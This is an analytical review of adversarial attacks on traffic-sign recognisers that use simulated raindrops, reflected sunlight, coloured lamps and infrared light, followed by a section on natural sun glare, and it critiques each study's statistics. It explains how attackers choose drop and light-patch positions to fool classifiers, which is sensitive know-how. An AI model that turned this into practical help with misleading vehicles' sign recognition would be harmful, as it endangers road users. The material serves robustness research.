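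With the rain pattern added, LeNet-5 misclassified 72% of 200 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures of animals and vehicles. ResNet-32 misclassified 67% and CapsNet 36%. Without the pattern, LeNet-5 misclassified about 25% of test images, ResNet-32 about 8% and CapsNet about 20%. If the 200 images were typical, the pattern added roughly 47, 59 and 16 percentage points, and so had the largest effect on ResNet-32, the most accurate of the three on clean images.

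### AdvRain: blurred drops in chosen places

*AdvRain* aims for drops that look natural in larger photographs. The program forms the outline of each drop from a circle and an oval, and merges two drops if the centre of one lies on the other. Inside the outline it applies a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

I′(i, j) = Σ W(a, b) · I(i + a, j + b) / Σ W(a, b),

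W(a, b) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−(a² + b²) / 2σ²).

I is the original image, I′ is the blurred image, and a and b are the distances from the pixel in rows and columns. The weight W is largest for the pixel itself and shrinks with distance at a rate set by σ. If σ is 3 pixels, a long black stroke 4 pixels wide on a white background keeps only about half its contrast. On a speed limit sign a few dozen pixels across, this could easily make a 3 look like an 8.

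The program also applies a fish-eye distortion, which bends the picture inside the drop as a curved water surface would. To place the drops, it uses a class activation map, a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the classifier's decision. In each round of the search, it tests several random positions within the most influential regions and keeps the one that reduces the classifier's accuracy most. The random search needs only the classifier's outputs, but Grad-CAM, which produces the map, needs the classifier's gradients, so the attack as described is not a black-box attack.

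A sticker on a lens cannot change from one picture to the next, so the team searched for a single pattern for each class of object. Such a pattern works best if the object is always in roughly the same part of the frame, as it often is in photograph collections, but road signs filmed from a moving car shift position. The team expected the attack to work on video mainly where the scene stays fairly constant.

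The experiments used ImageNet and Caltech-101, a smaller collection with 101 kinds of object. Neither is a traffic sign dataset. For ten classes, the team measured how accuracy fell as it added drops:

| Number of drops | VGG-19 on ImageNet: accuracy | ResNet-34 on Caltech-101: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 81% |
| 20 | 59% | 69% |
| 30 | 46% | 50% |
| 40 | 39% | 43% |

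VGG-19 normally misclassifies some ImageNet pictures, so the 100% presumably means that the team tested only pictures that the network initially classified correctly. Forty drops also change the picture considerably. Structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, was 0.89 with ten drops and 0.69 with forty.

Accuracy fell much more for some classes than for others. Ten drops reduced it to 43% for Walker hounds, and forty reduced it to 4%, while for parrots it was still 60% with forty drops. ImageNet has 120 dog breeds, many of them very alike, so losing a little detail is enough to make a classifier mistake one for another. Speed limit signs differ from each other in only a digit or two, so they may well be more like the hounds than the parrots, though *AdvRain* did not test this.

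The team also compared three arrangements of drops. Accuracy fell by 3% with drops in random positions, by 23% with a poor choice of positions and by 60% with the positions the search found. This suggests that the attack depends mainly on where the drops are. But each result seems to come from a single arrangement, and the paper does not give the number of drops. Random arrangements can differ a great deal, so a single harmless one is a weak baseline. Testing several hundred would give the average damage from ordinary drops, and comparing the worst few with the search's result would show how much the search adds.

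The paper's figures for 20 drops also disagree. In the abstract, the team reports that accuracy fell by more than 45% for VGG-19 and more than 40% for ResNet-34, but the table above gives falls of 41 and 31 percentage points for drops with a radius of 10 pixels. With a radius of 15 pixels, the falls were 63 and 45 points, so the abstract's figures do not closely match the results for either radius. For ten drops of the smaller size, the paper gives VGG-19's accuracy as 72% in one table and 76% in another. The general trend is clear, but differences of a few points are not worth interpreting.

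### Could a printer make these drops?

A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), describes raindrop attacks as patterns that an attacker prints on translucent stickers and fixes over the lens. *AdvRain* proposes the same procedure but reports no experiment with a printed sticker. All its accuracy figures come from drops that software added to stored images.

There is also a physical reason to doubt that a printed version would behave the same way. In the model from *Adversarial camera stickers*, fitted to photographs of real dots, a printed dot mixes its colour into the picture and leaves the details underneath fainter but still sharp. *AdvRain* blurs those details, and a sticker would have to bend light as water does to produce that effect. This would require a clear material of varying thickness, not ink on a flat film. Real drops or beads of clear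 gel might come closer, but they would be harder to place accurately.

The team acknowledged that the attack depends on the camera and lens, and on placing the sticker precisely. The dependence on the camera and lens matters a great deal on a car because, by the geometry above, a dot directly on the lens makes a blur several times wider than a distant sign. The simulated drops, by contrast, had a radius of 10 pixels in pictures 224 pixels wide.

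### AdvRD: drops learned from photographs

Liu and colleagues took their drops from photographs instead of drawing them with formulas. Their method, AdvRD, builds on the generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to make more convincing pictures.

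The training data were 1,119 pairs of photographs, each showing the same scene with and without drops. From the clean photograph and a list of 64 random numbers, called z, the generator produces a version with drops. Different values of z give different drops. Training adjusts the generator to reduce

L_G = L_gen + 100 · L_z + 100 · L_p + 0.8 · L_adv.

The first term, L_gen, falls when the discriminator classifies the generated picture as real. L_z keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal distribution, so that an attacker can later draw new values at random. L_p adds up the changes to all the pixels, which penalizes unnecessary changes where there is no drop.

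A generator trained without the last term seldom misled a classifier. Liu and colleagues therefore added a third network, an ordinary image classifier, and defined

L_adv = |L_C − η|.

L_C is this classifier's loss on the picture with drops, which rises as its confidence in the correct class falls. The term pushes L_C towards a chosen value η. If L_C is the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's score, then η = 2 corresponds to a score of about 14% and η = 10 to less than 0.01%. A larger η makes the drops more damaging but less realistic. The team chose η = 2.

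To measure realism, they used a statistical distance that compares two sets of images by the features a neural network extracts from them. They divided the distance between generated and real images of drops by the distance between two sets of real ones, so a ratio of 1 would mean the generated images were as close to real ones as real ones are to each other. The ratio was 1.023 at η = 2, rose slowly to 1.065 at η = 8 and reached 1.180 at η = 10.

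These ratios may overstate how well the method works, because the distance compares whole pictures, and most of each picture is background that the generator hardly changes. The same scenes without drops might also have scored fairly close to 1, but Liu and colleagues did not report that comparison.

Once the generator is trained, the attacker looks for a z whose drops fool the target classifier. In a white-box attack, the program follows the classifier's gradients for up to ten steps from each of 25 random starting points. In a black-box attack, it draws values of z at random and stops if one works. Against the ResNet-50 network, five draws gave a success rate of 51.2%, which would mean about a 13% chance per draw if the chance were the same for every draw and image. Training had already made the generator favour harmful drops, so these results don't show how often chance raindrops would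 fool the classifier.

In digital tests on traffic signs, AdvRD succeeded on 66.6% of GTSRB images and 72.6% of TT-100K images. The classifiers were ResNet-18 networks, which are considerably more modern than LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and had clean accuracies of 97.5% and 98.1%. Liu and colleagues noted that the objects remained complete and clearly visible in the altered images, and suggested that the drops mislead classifiers by shifting their attention. They also used the generated images as training data for a defence.

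### Real water in front of a screen

For the physical test, Liu and colleagues displayed clean images one at a time on a computer screen. They sprayed small drops of water at random onto a sheet of glass, then moved and turned it between the screen and a fixed camera. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier misread at least one frame in five seconds of video.

The team found a misleading frame for 59% of the GTSRB images and 54% of the TT-100K images. The figure was 92% for NIPS-17, a set of 1,000 general photographs, but the classifier was only 76% accurate on the clean images, and the team does not report whether it excluded those the classifier already misread.

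No optimiser placed the water, so in one sense the test measures the effect of random drops. But counting an image as a success if any frame fails amounts to a search through all the frames for the worst one. If the classifier misreads each frame with probability p, and the n frames are independent, the chance of at least one error is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The paper gives no frame rate. If the camera recorded 30 frames per second, or 150 per image, a classifier that misread only 0.6% of frames would give P = 1 − 0.994¹⁵⁰, or about 59%, the same as the GTSRB result.

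Consecutive frames are not really independent, because the glass moves only slightly between them. Five seconds of video might contain just five or ten distinct arrangements of drops over the sign. The fewer there are, the higher the error rate must be to explain the results:

| Independent views in five seconds | Error rate per view that gives 59% (GTSRB) | Error rate per view that gives 54% (TT-100K) |
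|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 59.0% | 54.0% |

The test result is therefore consistent with a very wide range of error rates. At the rate at the top of the table, raindrops would be a minor problem that any vote over several frames would remove. They would be a serious problem at the rates near the bottom, especially if the errors came in long runs. Liu and colleagues could narrow the range considerably by reporting the share of misread frames, which they can calculate from their existing videos.

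The experiment also lacks a control with dry glass. Filming a screen introduces flicker, interference patterns and slight changes of focus, any of which can change a label without water. If these effects misled the classifier in one frame in a thousand, about 14% of images would be misclassified at least once in 150 independent frames. The paper does not state how many images the team filmed, so readers cannot tell how precise the percentages are.

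The paper's examples suggest that classifiers made at least some of the errors with low confidence. One classifier mistook a crosswalk sign for "no right turn" with a confidence of only 22.3%, and a "no entry" sign for "no left turn" with 52.5%. It was more confident, at 78.9%, when it mistook a sign banning pedestrians and bicycles for one that bans only bicycles. A car that ignored low-confidence labels would avoid some of these errors but would sometimes have no label.

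### Rain in recent driving tests

Two studies from 2026 tested sign recognition, with no attacker involved, on video from real drives in the rain. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) used night-time video from Indian roads to test a system that finds signs, classifies them and combines up to five recent readings of each sign. The system found and correctly labelled 68.6% of sign appearances in the video recorded in rain, with drops on the lens, compared with 75.3% in a video of dense traffic without rain.

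This difference of about seven points does not isolate the effect of the drops, because the two videos show different signs, and rain also lowers contrast and makes wet roads glitter. Sign size cannot explain the difference, since the signs covered almost the same average area in both videos. Accuracy was even lower on unlit rural roads, at 62.1%, but the signs in that video were also much smaller.

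In the same test, averaged over the classes of sign, the system correctly labelled about 72% of real signs in dense traffic and 73% in rain. But the share of its labels that were correct fell from 75% in dense traffic to 54% in rain, so it produced many more labels in rain that were wrong or did not belong to any sign. Mishra and colleagues attributed the steady share of correctly labelled signs to the system keeping a label once it has settled on one, even if the next few readings are poor.

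*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. In about 35 minutes of driving through construction zones, its system recognised 21 of 39 signs showing 25 mph or 55 mph. It never confused the two speeds and raised one false alarm. The team blamed the missed signs on unstable predictions in poor visibility, such as rain at night or heavy fog. They had designed the system to favour reliable readings, so it probably gave no label in cases where a less cautious system would have given a wrong one.

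How long drops stay in front of a camera also depends on the car. Wipers can clear the windscreen in front of a camera mounted behind it. For exposed cameras, *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reviews water-repellent surfaces and sprays, and an ultrasonic device that shakes drops off the lens and costs more than 100 euros per camera. Filming the same signs from a moving car through wet and dry glass, and counting the errors in every frame, would answer most of the questions that the test with the screen left open.

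## Patches of sunlight and lamplight on the sign

Like a shadow, a patch of light changes the sign itself, but it brightens part of the sign instead of darkening it. The light may come from the sun through a gap in the trees, from a window that reflects the sun, or from a lamp. Stray light inside the lens is a separate problem because it leaves the sign unchanged. Hsiao and colleagues built an attack around such patches and tested it on traffic signs. They pointed out that this kind of error can happen without an attacker, since reflections from a car's own headlights might make it misread a dimly lit stop sign. *RFLA* adds colours and a choice of shapes. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Adversarial Catoptric Light*, shone coloured lamps on objects at night ("catoptric" means reflected by a mirror).

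### Why light is not a shadow in reverse

A light patch can be simulated by reusing the shadow formula with a factor above 1, which increases the lightness L. When Hsiao and colleagues compared the result with a photograph of a lit sign, it did not reproduce the change in saturation, or strength of colour, in the red parts of the sign or the reflections on the black parts.

Some of the light that hits a sign enters the paint and comes back with the paint's colour. The rest bounces off the glossy surface and keeps the colour of the light source. Suppose that white paint sends 80 units of light to the camera and black print sends 4. A lamp that doubles the illumination raises these to 160 and 8. If the gloss adds another 20 units to each, the totals are 180 and 28. The white is then 2.25 times as bright as before and the black is 7 times as bright, so no single factor fits both. On a red area,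 gloss from a white lamp adds equal amounts of red, green and blue, which makes the red paler. Overexposure makes it paler still, because once the red channel reaches its maximum, only green and blue can rise.

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with an infrared lamp in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*. The lamp's light adds to the daylight already on the sign, affects the camera's red channel most, and has less effect as the daylight gets stronger. They therefore also rejected a model that changes only brightness.

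### Learning the light from pairs of images

Hsiao and colleagues trained a neural network, the generator G, to add the light. It receives a clean image x and a mask M, which is 1 where the light falls and 0 elsewhere, and returns the change to each pixel. The simulated image is

x_sim = x + G(x, M).

Each clean training image has a partner x̃ that shows the same sign with light on it. Training reduces the mean squared pixel difference between x_sim and x̃. Because the generator takes both the sign and the mask as input, it can learn to render the same beam differently on red paint and black print.

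For the digital tests, the team simulated the light in the partner images instead of photographing it. They chose four images from each class and adjusted the colours of each by hand until a patch looked natural. Software then produced 100 versions of each image with patches of random position and size, giving 17,200 pairs for the 43 German classes. The generator therefore learned from the team's judgement of what light looks like. The imitation may be good, but the paper reports no measurement to support it, such as the one Zhong and colleagues made of the darkness of shadows.

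Only the physical tests used real light. The team filmed each scene with and without a light patch, and software compared the frames to find the lit pixels. On black lettering the difference was so small that the software did not detect it at first, and the team had to blur the result to fill the gaps. So the reflections on black print, which were one of the two reasons for building the generator, cannot have been strong on all of these signs.

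### Following the slope without seeing it

The light patch is a circle with centre (m, n) and radius r. The attack searches for the circle that most increases the classifier's cross-entropy loss. It uses zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates gradients from score differences. Zhong and colleagues tried this method for shadows but abandoned it.

For the centre of the circle, one step works as follows. The program measures the loss at the current position, then moves the circle slightly to the right and measures it again, and does the same with a small move downwards. If δ_m and δ_n are the two changes in the loss, the new centre is

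(m, n) + γ · (δ_m, δ_n) / √(δ_m² + δ_n²),

where γ is the step size. Suppose the loss is 0.80 at the current position, 0.92 after the move to the right and 0.75 after the move down. Then δ_m = 0.12 and δ_n = −0.05, and the square root is 0.13. With γ = 2, the centre moves by 2 × 0.12/0.13 = 1.85 pixels to the right and 2 × (−0.05)/0.13 = −0.77 pixels downwards, which means 0.77 pixels up. The program then measures the slope again at the new position. It can adjust the radius in the same way, with one more measurement per step.

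Dividing by the square root makes every step the same length, however gentle the slope. But where the loss is almost flat, the direction means little, so the program restarts from a random position. It also repeats the search several times, partly to avoid getting stuck on a minor peak.

The circle seems to suit this method better than the triangular shadow did. Hsiao and colleagues plotted the loss for a circle with a radius of 10 pixels at every position in one picture, and concluded that the slope was a usable guide. Moving such a circle one pixel sideways lights about 20 new pixels along one edge and stops lighting about 20 along the other, so the loss seldom stays exactly the same.

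The search space is also much smaller, because a circle of fixed radius has only 1,024 possible centres in a 32-by-32-pixel image. An attacker could try them all, so the attack would be feasible without the search algorithm, which only reduces the number of queries.

### Results for bright and dark images

Hsiao and colleagues attacked two classifiers on each dataset. In the table below, CNN-1 is LISA-CNN or GTSRB-CNN, depending on the dataset. CNN-2 is a publicly available design that had reached 99.7% accuracy on GTSRB, and the team retrained it for LISA. They sorted the images by average lightness, treated those above 60 as day and those between 10 and 30 as night, and left out the rest.

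| Images | Classifier | Accuracy before the attack | Success rate, 40 queries | Success rate, 120 queries | Success rate, 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, day | CNN-1 | 91.5% | 50.4% | 65.1% | 75.2% |
| GTSRB, day | CNN-2 | 98.5% | 49.2% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| GTSRB, night | CNN-1 | 93.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| GTSRB, night | CNN-2 | 98.8% | 85.6% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| LISA, day | CNN-1 | 99.9% | 76.0% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
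| LISA, day | CNN-2 | 99.9% | 63.8% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| LISA, night | CNN-1 | 99.2% | 76.1% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| LISA, night | CNN-2 | 99.2% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The team chose 120 queries because the success rate levelled off there in almost every case. For bright German signs, however, it rose by another 10 or 11 points between 120 and 400 queries. At 120 queries, the eight success rates ranged from 60.9% to 98.8% and averaged 81.9%, although the paper's text gives an average of 79%.

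On GTSRB, the attack's success rate was 29 points higher on dark images for CNN-1 and 32.5 points higher for CNN-2. Hsiao and colleagues wrote that they did not see this trend on LISA, and suggested that LISA's many night pictures had made the classifiers more robust in the dark. Their results match this for CNN-1, where the success rate rose by only 5 points on dark images, from 82.2% to 87.3%, but not for CNN-2, where it rose by nearly 26 points, from 73.0% to 98.8%. If both networks learned from the same night pictures, those pictures cannot fully explain the results.

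A simpler reason for the high rates on dark images may be that they leave more room for brightening. A pixel with a value of 40 can rise by 215 before reaching the maximum of 255, while a pixel at 200 can rise by only 55. The same applies to signs in daytime shade, which may well make up some of the "night" images, since the team sorted them by brightness and not by time of day. A flat mirror can at most double the light on a sign in full sun, but on a sign in deep shade the same beam could make the lit area six or seven times as bright as the rest.

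Small differences in the table should not carry much weight. The attack's daytime success rate against GTSRB's CNN-1 was 68.4% with 160 queries and 66.8% with 200. Adding queries to the same search should not lower the rate, so each figure probably comes from a separate run with its own random starting points.

The team also compared circles with other shapes, using 100 images from each dataset and 120 queries per image. On LISA, circles had a success rate of 63.2%, ellipses 50.5% and triangles 29.5%. On GTSRB, the rates were 81.3%, 82.3% and 68.8%, in the same order. These rates are weak evidence of which shape is most dangerous, because the query limit affected the results. A circle is a kind of ellipse, so a complete search over ellipses could never do worse than one over circles. The ellipse search on LISA must therefore have run out of queries, as the team suspected. The limit affects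 triangles more, because their six coordinates require about seven measurements per step.

The percentages in this comparison fit totals of 96 and 95 images, not 100. This suggests the team left out the few images the classifier misclassified before the attack, which is the stricter way to count. If they did the same in the main test, the 8.5% of bright German signs that CNN-1 already misclassified do not inflate the result.

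Lighting also affects newer models than the four networks that MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models in *When Lighting Deceives*. In one of their examples, OpenCLIP recognised a stop sign with 99.9% confidence in normal light but only 23.9% in unusual light. However, they changed the lighting of the whole scene, not just a patch on the sign.

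### Four signs on a campus

Hsiao and colleagues ran the physical test on four working traffic signs on their campus. By day they reflected sunlight onto each sign with a round mirror, and at night they used a flashlight. They first filmed each sign for 20 seconds with light on it and used the video to adjust the generator to that sign, instead of optimising over many simulated distances and angles. They then used the search to choose a position for the patch.

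The classifier misread all four signs in both conditions. It mistook a general warning sign for one indicating right of way at the next junction, with 62% confidence by day and 99% at night. The simulated and real images also looked alike, which is some evidence that the adjusted generator works.

The attack succeeded on all four signs tested, but four is a small sample. If the attack worked on only two thirds of all signs, it would still fool all four randomly chosen signs about one time in five. Retesting the same four signs at night adds less evidence than testing four new ones would. The paper doesn't report success rates by distance or viewing angle, or compare the patch with one placed elsewhere on the same sign.

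The position of the camera probably matters a great deal at night. Road signs have a retroreflective surface that sends light back towards its source. A flashlight patch would therefore look brightest to a camera beside the flashlight and much dimmer to a car approaching from another direction. A car's own headlights do not have this limitation, because the sign reflects their light back to the car, but they usually light the whole sign rather than one small part.

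### RFLA: coloured shapes of reflected light

In *RFLA*, the team reflected light from a mirror through coloured plastic sheets and paper cut-outs. They described every shape by a circle and a few angles. A corner at angle a₁ on a circle with centre (x, y) and radius r has the coordinates

x₁ = x + r · sin a₁, y₁ = y + r · cos a₁,

and the point directly opposite is (2x − x₁, 2y − y₁). One such pair plus a third point makes a triangle, which always has a right angle, and two pairs make a rectangle. A particle swarm adjusts the circle, the angles, the colour and the opacity to lower the score of the correct class.

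The digital test on traffic signs used 200 images of stop signs, with a mask to keep the shapes on the sign:

| Shape | Success rate against LISA-CNN | Success rate against GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 68.5% | 100% |
| Rectangle | 92.5% | 100% |
| Pentagon | 93.5% | 100% |
| Hexagon | 97.5% | 100% |

The team suggested that shapes with more corners worked better against LISA-CNN because they cover more of the sign. This is consistent with the geometry, since within a circle of radius r, the largest of these triangles has an area of r², the largest rectangle 2r² and the largest hexagon about 2.6r². GTSRB-CNN was easier to fool than LISA-CNN here but harder to fool in the digital shadow tests, so neither network is more robust overall.

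The success rates are high partly because the search is very large. The settings allow 50 circles with 50 shapes each, and up to 200 rounds. If every shape takes one query per round, one image could take up to 500,000 queries, compared with the 120 that Hsiao and colleagues chose.

A more basic problem is that the simulated shapes do not always behave like light. The software mixes the colour c into each pixel x with an opacity α of up to 0.7:

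x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · c.

Mixing pure blue (0, 0, 255) into a white pixel (240, 240, 240) with α = 0.6 raises the blue value to 249 but lowers red and green to 96. Real blue light would add blue without removing any red or green, so the formula describes a coloured film stuck to the sign better than a beam of light. The search could also choose black. Hu and Shi reported a 73.9% success rate for black "light" in simulation, while acknowledging that no lamp can produce it. The high success rates on stop signs therefore include results from shapes that no light source could reproduce.

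For its physical tests, *RFLA* limited the search to eight colours: white and those of seven plastic sheets. The researchers measured the colours of the reflected light, which differed noticeably from those of the sheets. They then printed six images from a general photograph collection, shone a rectangle of light in each colour on each print, and photographed the result from two metres away. This gave 48 photographs with sunlight and 48 with a flashlight.

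The attack succeeded in 39 of 48 photographs (81.25%) in sunlight and 42 of 48 (87.5%) with the flashlight. None of the classifiers in these tests was a traffic sign classifier. Each rate also comes from only six images, each tested with eight colours, so the 48 results are not independent. The six failures with the flashlight, for example, could all have come from one colour or one image. The paper gives no physical success rate for the traffic sign classifiers, only examples of a stop sign under reflected light with the labels that GTSRB-CNN gave.

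### Coloured lamps at night

Hu and Shi saw their attack as a complement to shadow attacks, which need strong light. Their simulated patch is a polygon with a colour and an intensity, and a genetic algorithm searches for the combination that most reduces the correct class's score. In each round, it replaces the least effective tenth of the candidates with new random ones. Triangles with an intensity of 0.6 caused ResNet-50 to misclassify 87.9% of 1,000 general photographs that it had originally classified correctly, after an average of about 185 queries.

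The outdoor test used 103 phone photographs of street signs with coloured light projected onto them. ResNet-50 misclassified 86 of them (83.5%). The network was trained on the ImageNet classes, so an error means only that it did not recognise the object as a street sign. The result is no evidence that the light could make a classifier mistake one speed limit for another.

Images from these attacks that fool one network also fool others surprisingly often. Hu and Shi tested the images that had fooled ResNet-50 on seven other standard networks, which misclassified 47% to 77% of the digital images but 97% to 100% of the photographs. The same pattern appears in *RFLA*. Digital rectangles made to fool ResNet-50 also fooled two other networks in about 44% of cases, yet in the physical test the attack had exactly the same success rate on all three networks.

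Both teams took this as evidence that the attack carries over well between networks. But photographing a patch tuned to one network should not make it more effective against others. The photographs may have been hard to classify wherever the light fell, since a printed picture or a street at night differs from most training images even without a patch. Testing the networks on photographs of the same objects without the added light would have settled the question, but neither paper reports those results.

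### Light in random places

Both studies include a random baseline in their digital tests, which Zhong and colleagues did not report for shadows. *RFLA* reports average success rates for white triangles of 81.5% with random search and 95.1% with optimised search, across six networks and 1,000 general photographs. Hu and Shi report 79.9% for random triangles and 87.9% for optimised ones at an intensity of 0.6. At 0.5, the random triangles did slightly better, with 71.2% against 69.8%. That may be a copying error, since 69.8% is also the figure for optimised triangles at 0.4.

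The optimiser adds only 8 to 14 points over random patches, but neither paper states how many random patches it tried on each image. If there was only one, chance patches of that strength would cause an error about four times in five, and a light patch in almost any position would be dangerous. If the random search in *RFLA* tried 50 patches and stopped at the first success, a 3.3% chance of error per patch would be enough to reach 81.5%. The risk to a car that passes one sign with one patch on it would be very different in these two cases.

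Hsiao and colleagues reported no random baseline for traffic signs, and their high success rates after very few queries are no substitute for one. Against GTSRB's CNN-1 on dark images, their search reached 93.8% success within 40 queries, but blind guessing would do equally well if each guess had a 6.7% chance of success on every sign. They did compare their method with a random search and a particle swarm, but they measured the loss each achieved, not the share of labels changed. Their method was slightly behind at first and ahead later. They noted that a higher loss does not necessarily mean the classifier mislabels more images.

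The missing error rate for a randomly placed patch would take little extra work to measure. Plotting the loss for every circle position already required a query at each pixel. The remaining work would be to count the positions at which the label changed and repeat the process for a few hundred signs.

### Where natural light ends

Hsiao and colleagues argued that natural light, unlike light from lasers and projectors, cannot carry a specially designed pattern and may fall on a sign without any attacker. Etim and Szefer, who used fallen leaves instead, objected that attacks with shadows and flashlights still rely on human-made means. Both views have some merit, because "natural" can refer to the source of the light, the shape of the patch or the way it got there. Sunlight from a hand-held mirror, for example, has a natural source, but the shape and placement of the patch are artificial.

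A single circular patch is a doubtful model of natural sunlight. Sunlight through small gaps in leaves does make round spots, because each spot is a blurred image of the sun. Their width is roughly the distance to the gap divided by 108, so leaves three metres from a sign produce spots about 3 cm across. A 20 cm spot would need a gap more than 20 metres away, and it would be faint if the gap were small. Real dappled light also puts many overlapping spots on a sign rather than one. Hsiao and colleagues suggested that circles work well as attacks partly because perfect circles are rare in the classifiers' training images. If so, they are probably rare on real signs too, and results for a single clean circle are weak evidence about the effect of ordinary sunlight.

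Windows are a more likely source of large patches. The sun moves a quarter of a degree per minute, so the reflection from a fixed window ten metres from the sign drifts across it by up to about 4 cm a minute. As with a moving shadow, a patch that had to be in an exact position would cause errors only briefly. None of these studies filmed such reflections on real signs.

Adding colour makes the attack less likely to happen by chance. Brake lights and shop signs throw coloured light on their surroundings, but they don't form a sharp green hexagon in the middle of a stop sign. Hu and Shi described their coloured patches as natural and laser or projector patterns as man-made. Yet the most successful of the 27 colours in their digital test, at 96.6%, was magenta, which few outdoor light sources produce.

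Lasers and projectors are clearly artificial. In Hu and Shi's outdoor comparison, an earlier laser attack succeeded 77.4% of the time, and they considered it prone to aiming errors. A projector can put almost any image on a sign, but Zimmer and colleagues noted that the light it needs is conspicuous.

These attacks usually alter the light falling on an ordinary sign, but the one in *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) alters the sign and uses ordinary light. The attacker adds retroreflective patches that match the sign's colours by day and stand out only when the approaching car's headlights strike them.

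Infrared attacks do not need to look natural, because people cannot see the light. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, put a rotating display of infrared lamps in front of a stop sign and filmed it from 5 to 20 metres using a camera with no infrared filter. ResNet-50, trained on German signs, misread at least 99.7% of the frames. It read every frame correctly when the display was in place but the lamps were off. The tests with visible light lack this control. The attack works only at dusk or at night, because a camera's exposure in bright daylight is too short to capture the whole rotating pattern.

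## Sun glare in the camera

A low sun ahead can hide a clean, undamaged road sign from a driver or a camera. In a camera, sunlight entering the lens spreads over parts of the picture beyond the sun itself. Unlike a patch of sunlight on the sign, this glare leaves the sign unchanged. Most of the evidence comes from natural glare, with no attacker, and concerns detecting signs in whole frames more than classifying cropped signs.

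### How a low sun degrades the picture

*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) distinguishes direct glare, where a low sun shines into the camera, from indirect glare, where a wet road or other shiny surface reflects the sun. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds oncoming headlights at night and light reflected off snow or ice.

The simplest effect is saturation. A pixel on the sensor can record only a limited amount of light, and anything above the limit comes out as the same maximum value, usually 255. The area around the sun turns a uniform white, and a sign inside that area disappears. The camera can shorten its exposure to shrink the white area, but this darkens the rest of the picture.

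A second effect reaches much further from the sun. Dust, scratches and the glass surfaces themselves scatter some of the sunlight, which settles over the picture as a veil. The veil adds light to bright and dark areas alike, so it lowers the contrast between them. Suppose a pale area of a sign sends 200 units of light to the sensor and a dark area sends 50:

| Invented situation | Pale area | Dark area | Ratio |
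|---|---|---|---|
| No glare | 200 | 50 | 4.0 |
| Veil adds 100 | 300 | 150 | 2.0 |
| Same veil, exposure halved | 150 | 75 | 2.0 |
| Sign in shade, no veil | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Sign in shade, veil adds 100 | 140 | 110 | 1.3 |

Halving the exposure does not restore the contrast, because it reduces both areas by the same factor. Shade that covers the whole sign does not change the ratio either, for the same reason. The last row is the realistic case, because when the sun is in front of the camera it is behind the sign, so the side facing the car is usually in shade. Even a moderate veil can then remove most of the contrast.

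The third effect is a set of bright spots called ghosts, which form when light bounces between the lens elements before it reaches the sensor. A ghost is usually a polygon in the shape of the camera's aperture, as *Toward Flare-Free Images* (2023) explains, and its colour depends on the lens coating. Veils and ghosts vary greatly from camera to camera. *Toward Real Flare Removal* (2023) lists among the causes the lens, its protective glass, manufacturing defects, scratches, dust, and the position and strength of the light.

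The position of a ghost is at least predictable. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, moved a flashlight around in front of a camera and found that each ghost obeyed

G = O − (A − O)/r,

where A is the position of the light source in the image, O is the centre of the image, G is the position of the ghost, and r is a constant for that ghost. If r = 2 and the sun is 300 pixels to the right of the centre and 200 above it, the ghost is 150 pixels to the left and 100 below. On a straight road the sun and its ghosts hardly move in the frame, so a ghost may cover an approaching sign in only a few frames. The veil can last for the whole approach.

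### GLARE: signs filmed against the sun

The usual sign datasets contain little or no strong sun glare. Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) tried to fill this gap in *GLARE*. They started with 463 videos, just over 40 hours in all, from three dashboard cameras in and around Orlando, Florida. They kept the 163 videos that contained glare and extracted the stretches in which glare and a traffic sign appeared together. This left 18 minutes and 11 seconds of footage from 33 videos, about 0.75% of the original recording.

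The team labelled every fifth frame and kept at most 30 frames of any one sign. This produced 2,157 images with signs from 41 classes, and the smallest sign measured 6 by 14 pixels. The team judged by eye what counted as glare, and included scenes with a clear sun, a sun among bright clouds, a sun hidden behind clouds, and interference from the camera's settings.

They then tested seven detectors, which have to find a sign in the whole frame as well as name it. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. For each class, average precision combines the share of signs that the detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct, and mAP is the mean over all classes. A report is correct only if its box overlaps the labelled box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The stricter version, mAP 0.5:0.95,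 averages the scores for ten required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

This measure penalizes small position errors heavily when signs are small. If a detector places a 10-by-10-pixel box two pixels too far to the right, its box and the correct one share 80 pixels and together cover 120, an overlap of 0.67. The detection passes at only four of the ten levels, although the label may be right and the error would hardly matter to a car. A score of 20 therefore does not mean that the detector found a fifth of the signs.

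| Detector | Trained on LISA: mAP 0.5:0.95 | Trained on GLARE: mAP 0.5:0.95 | Trained on both: mAP 0.5:0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 19.7 | 35.8 | 44.1 |
| YOLOv5 | 14.9 | 37.5 | 42.4 |
| Deformable DETR | 24.1 | 40.8 | 46.8 |
| Faster R-CNN (Swin) | 20.6 | 45.2 | 48.7 |
| YOLOX | 10.0 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| TOOD | 31.2 | 42.6 | 49.8 |
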